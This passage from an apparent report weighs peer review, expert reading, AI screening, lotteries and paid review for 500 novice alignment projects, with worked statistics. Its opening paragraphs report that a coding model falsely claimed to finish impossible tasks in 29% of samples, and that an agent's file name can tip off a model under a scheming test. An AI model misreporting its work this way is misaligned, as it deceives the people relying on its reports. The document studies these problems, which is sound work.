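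Other mistakes are easy to fix but unlike those a person would make. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that the researchers are checking whether it secretly pursues its own aims. Someone reviewing the report would probably not think to check the file names. Agents are also often dishonest in more ordinary ways when tasks are hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

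They argue that these errors will be harder to catch than human ones, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss each kind. They concede that human researchers also make undetected errors, and that science usually corrects them when later work fails. In alignment, that correction may come too late if an overconfident assessment has already led a company to deploy a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI-generated studies to share more of their mistakes than human ones do, because the same few models produce them. Ten fellows who used the same agent might reach the same wrong conclusion in studies that looked independent, and a reviewer would reasonably count that as strong evidence. If the reviewer then asked the same model for a second opinion, it would probably miss the mistake too. Fellows could make such cases easier to spot by stating which model did which part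 of the work, as long as reviewers didn't mark them down for saying so.

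## Sorting 500 novice projects: a worked example

Suppose several fellowships and hackathons produce 500 early-stage projects, and the best 50 deserve an expert's time. Each author reviews three other people's projects, so every project gets three reviews, and the organisers average the scores. Nobody has published a trial like this for alignment research, but ALMA's figures allow a rough forecast of how many of the best 50 would reach an expert.

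### From agreement to accuracy

1. ALMA's reviewers order about 56.5% of pairs the same way, which the arcsine formula converts to a correlation of about 0.2. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two separate panels of three such reviewers would correlate at 0.43.
2. Two panels correlate only because each partly reflects what a very large pool of peers would say. If each panel correlates with the pool's average at c, the panels correlate with each other at c × c. So c is √0.43, or about 0.65.
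3. Assume that scores follow a normal distribution. If the large pool would put a project x standard deviations above the mean, its three-review average will be centred on 0.65x, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.43), or 0.76.

The 50th-best project of 500 is about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Its average score is centred on 0.84, so it ranks in the top half by score about 87% of the time but in the top 50 only 28% of the time. Better projects have better odds, though even the best would miss the top 50 almost one time in five. On average, keeping the top-scoring half of the batch retains about 46 of the 50 best projects, compared with 25 by chance. Keeping only the 50 top-scoring projects retains about 21, compared with 5 by chance.

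The same scores are therefore quite safe to use for discarding weak projects, but not for picking out the best ones. Only about 13 of the 500 projects would score high enough to have a better than even chance of being among the best 50.

These figures depend on how much reviewers agree. If their scores correlated at only 0.1, as in the TASTE study, the top half would retain about 42 and the top 50 would include about 16. At 0.3, roughly the figure for individual NeurIPS reviewers, the numbers would be 48 and 26. Novice projects probably vary more in quality than ALMA's proposals do, which would make them easier to sort. Having a few projects far better than a normal distribution would predict would also help.

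ALMA's old panels used scores the same way, dropping roughly the lowest-scoring 30% of proposals before each meeting. That cut would reduce these 500 projects to 350, including 49 of the best 50.

The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally noisy about every project, but Carpenter and Corvillón found that the ten ranks a proposal received typically varied by about 1.9 places for the weakest 5% and 2.8 for those in the middle. Random ranking would give about 2.9. Some of the agreement about weak proposals is automatic, since a proposal can only finish last if most reviewers rank it low. But if reviewers do agree more about weak work, discarding it is a little safer than the calculation suggests.

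### When peers share a mistake

The 0.65 measures how well three reviews predict what peers in general would say. Whether those reviews identify good research also depends on how closely peers' shared opinion matches a project's real value. Nobody has measured this for alignment research, since MATS compared plan grades with mentors' scores of fellows rather than with the value of projects.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the shared opinion correlates with real value at 0.5. If reviewers' individual errors are unrelated to value, the three-review average correlates with value at 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.33. Keeping the top half by average score now retains about 36 of the best 50 projects, and picking the top 50 finds about 11 of them.

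| Reviews per project | Best 50 kept in the top half, if peers' shared opinion is right | Found by picking the top 50 | Kept in the top half, if it correlates with value at 0.5 | Found by picking the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 33 | 9 |
| 3 | 46 | 21 | 36 | 11 |
| 10 | 50 | 31 | 39 | 14 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 50 | 42 | 16 |
| Chance | 25 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

If peers' shared opinion is right, enough reviewers will eventually find every good project. If it is only half right, going from three to ten reviews per project takes 3,500 extra reviews and finds about three more good projects. In that case, no number of reviewers can find more than about 16, because averaging removes only the errors that reviewers don't share.

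A judge with different blind spots would help more. Suppose an expert's scores are as noisy as a peer's, but the errors are purely random. One score from that expert would correlate with real value at √0.2, or 0.45, compared with 0.42 for the average of ten peers who share some of their errors. Experts in a young field may well share some of the peers' mistakes, though, which would shrink the advantage.

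Organisers could try to measure how closely peers' opinions match experts', but it would take a lot of reading. Suppose two experts each scored the same 100 randomly chosen projects and agreed with each other no more than ALMA's reviewers do. The peers' average would correlate with the experts' average at about 0.38 if both groups shared an underlying opinion, and at 0.19 if their opinions correlated at 0.5. The standard error would be about 0.09, so 200 expert readings would only just distinguish the two cases. They would also not show whether the experts were right.

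### What happens to unusual projects

Using 0.5 assumes that the peers' mistakes are scattered at random over the batch. Peers may instead be right about most projects but mark down unusual ones, such as a proposal from an unfamiliar school of thought, which would be more worrying.

Suppose a few of the best 50 projects are unusual, and peers in general rate each of them one standard deviation lower than it deserves. That penalty would make a project better than 84% of the batch look average. A penalty of two standard deviations would do the same to a project better than 98% of the batch.

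| Project among the best 50 | Chance of reaching the top half | Chance of reaching the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 43% |
| Unusual, one-step penalty | 73% | 16% |
| Unusual, two-step penalty | 42% | 4% |
| Any project, in a lottery | 50% | 10% |

With a two-step penalty, an excellent unusual project would do better in a lottery than under peer review. Its chance of reaching the top half would fall from 42% with three reviewers to 23% with unlimited reviewers, because it could no longer get lucky by drawing sympathetic ones. Cortes and Lawrence had this danger in mind when they warned against treating consistency as the goal.

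ALMA offers some reassurance about unusual topics, because handing the judging to applicants there didn't narrow the range of subjects. Carpenter and Corvillón checked what share of the keywords submitted each year, from a list of 58, appeared among the top 15% of proposals. The average was 87% under both panels and applicants. A computer analysis that sorted the proposals into 100 topics by their text gave 75% for panels and 79% for applicants. But a proposal on a familiar topic can still have an unfamiliar idea, and keywords can't show how those proposals fared.

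Letting authors reply before a rejection is final would protect some unusual work, since misreading was a common cause of disagreement in TASTE. Large conferences don't always allow this. The alignment track at AAAI's 2026 conference scheduled its first round of rejections for 12 September and author responses for 7–13 October, so authors rejected in the first round had no chance to respond. A fellowship could invite each rejected author to send one paragraph on what the reviewers misunderstood, and have a new reviewer read it.

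### Comparing designs

If a review takes an hour, reviewing each of 500 projects three times takes 1,500 hours, or three hours per author. One draft pay scale for the Alignment Journal offers reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, or $200 for a five-page plan. At that rate, having an expert read each project once would cost $100,000.

| Design | Cost beyond the peers' 1,500 hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
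| Peers alone pick the top 50 | None | Misses 29 of the best 50, or 39 if peers' opinion is half right |
| Peers discard half, then experts read the rest | $50,000 | Nobody sees what the peers wrongly discarded |
| The same, plus expert spot checks on 50 rejects | $60,000 | Too few checks to measure small losses |
| AI screen for checkable faults | $500 to $15,000 | Poor at judging importance, and repeats its mistakes across the batch |
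| Discussion of disputed projects | About 250 hours of peers' time | May produce agreement without accuracy |
| Lottery among the middle group | Almost nothing | Gives up some good projects if the scores are sound |

**Expert reading.** An expert may not recognise a good project. Suppose peers are half right, and each of the surviving 250 projects gets one reading from an expert whose scores are as noisy as a peer's but who doesn't share the peers' mistake. Choosing 50 projects by a sensibly weighted combination of peer and expert scores would find at most about 17 of the best 50, which is better than 11 but still leaves out most of them. Organisers would do better to give the projects near the cut-off a second expert reading.

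**Spot checks.** The 250 rejects would contain about four of the best 50 projects if peers are right and about 14 if they are half right. An expert who read 50 random rejects would expect to find fewer than one of them in the first case and about three in the second. If the expert could recognise a good project, finding none would be decent evidence against the second case, in which it would happen only about 4% of the time.

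**AI screening.** AAAI's system cost under $1 a paper, and specialist review services charge about $30. Publishers already automate routine checks on a large scale. According to the Alignment Journal's survey of such tools, Springer Nature used one in 2025 to check nearly half a million manuscripts for problems such as missing ethics declarations, and Frontiers uses software that helps filter out roughly 35% of submissions before an editor sees them.

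Judging merit is harder to automate. The survey also describes an early comparison of model and human ratings by The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research in economics and related fields. The strongest models' ratings correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with each other. However, each comparison had only 33 to 45 paired evaluations, and matching human reviewers isn't a high standard.

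An AI screen that wrongly rejected 10% of sound projects would lose about five of the best 50, more than the peers lose by discarding half the batch when their opinion is right. It is safer to send flagged projects back to their authors, who can fix the problem or explain why it isn't one.

The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation* uses AI to help allocate expert time. The website combines AI scores with human ratings to score papers from 0 to 100 by how much they would benefit from independent evaluation. Staff make the final choice. Raters can hide the existing scores until they have given their own, so that the AI scores don't influence theirs. The tool is at an early stage, and its scores measure priority for evaluation rather than quality.

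**Discussion.** Three reviewers who each pass half of the projects, and whose scores correlate at 0.2, would be unanimous about only 35% of them, compared with 25% by chance. Discussing each of the remaining 325 or so projects for fifteen minutes would take the three reviewers about 245 hours of combined time. Most of that time would probably be wasted, since separate pairs of researchers in TASTE agreed no more often after talking. It makes more sense to discuss only disputes over facts, such as when one reviewer has found leaked test data and the others haven't.

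AI might settle some factual disputes. In 2025, Allen-Zhu and Xu proposed that reviewers and authors argue their cases to an AI arbitrator instead of trying to convince each other. They reason that following an argument between two informed people is easier than writing a good review, and they tested the idea on a real ICLR rejection. The Alignment Journal's team finds this promising for factual disputes but less so for disputes about importance, which often depend on experience that people can't easily put into words.

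**A lottery.** Research funders have used partial lotteries since 2013, when New Zealand's Health Research Council adopted one. The Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. Reviewers still score the proposals, and the scores determine each proposal's chance of funding. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes uncertainty about which proposals are better as a key motivation for randomizing, and suggests expressing that uncertainty by giving each proposal a range instead of a single score. It also cites surveys in which most PhD-level scientists supported adding some randomness to grant decisions.

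Suppose the 25 highest-scoring projects go straight to experts, and the other 25 expert places go by lottery to projects ranked 26th to 250th. If peers are right, experts would then see about 17 of the best 50 projects, instead of 21 without the lottery. If peers are half right, experts would see about 10 instead of 11, so the lottery excludes fewer of the best projects when the scores are poor. It raises the chance that experts see an excellent project with a two-step penalty only from about 4% to 6%, so it does little to protect unusual work.

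A better argument for the lottery is that it produces evidence. Winning and losing projects in the same draw differ only by luck, so organisers can later compare them to see whether expert attention helped. They can also check whether the scores predicted which winners did well.

### Paying reviewers: the Alignment Journal

Instead of asking many novices to read everything, a field could pay a few suitable people to read selected papers closely. This is the approach of the Alignment Journal, which opened to all submissions in October, according to MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*. Its published plans, some of them tentative, describe the process as follows:

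1. An editor screens each submission with help from AI, which looks for errors that the editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. The editor also gets rougher signals, such as whether a detector thinks AI wrote most of the text, which are a reason to look more closely but not to reject. The AI doesn't reject papers. If it proves accurate, the journal may later return flagged papers to their authors automatically.
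2. The editor recruits reviewers, partly from AI suggestions. The journal lists papers under review on its website so that researchers can nominate themselves.
3. The reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are.
4. Reviewers file their own reports before they see one written by AI. The team accepts that this may waste some time if the AI finds something the reviewers missed, but thinks it is better than having everyone start from the same report.
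5. If the journal accepts the paper, it names the reviewers by default and publishes a summary by one of them of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers.

Reviewers would typically earn between $500 and $2,000. The draft scale doubles the basic fee for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600, while an excellent one, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500. In the trial at a 2025 conference, reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors afterwards, so the Alignment Journal's team may tie some of the pay to the later discussion.

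Publishing the names of reviewers who approve a paper gives them a reason to be careful, because other researchers will see what they approved. Reviewers who reject a paper stay anonymous, and the team concedes that one could still unfairly reject a good paper without anyone outside finding out. A cautious reviewer might even prefer to reject a doubtful paper, since only approving it puts their reputation at risk.

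Most novice projects wouldn't qualify for the Alignment Journal, which looks for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. It declines benchmark papers without review, along with evaluations that lack a theoretical advance and reports of what someone found inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. It welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, and negative results, including instructive failures. Submissions must already be public as preprints, so a proposal or a weekend's results would rarely be ready.

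Cost would also be a problem. At the $3,000 per paper that the team considers reasonable, full review of the 50 projects that peers ranked highest would cost $150,000. Of that, $87,000 would go to projects outside the best 50 if the peers' opinion was right, and $117,000 if it was half right. Money may not be enough to find reviewers quickly. The Alignment Journal's website recently listed four papers under review that needed nine reviewers in total, and three had signed up.
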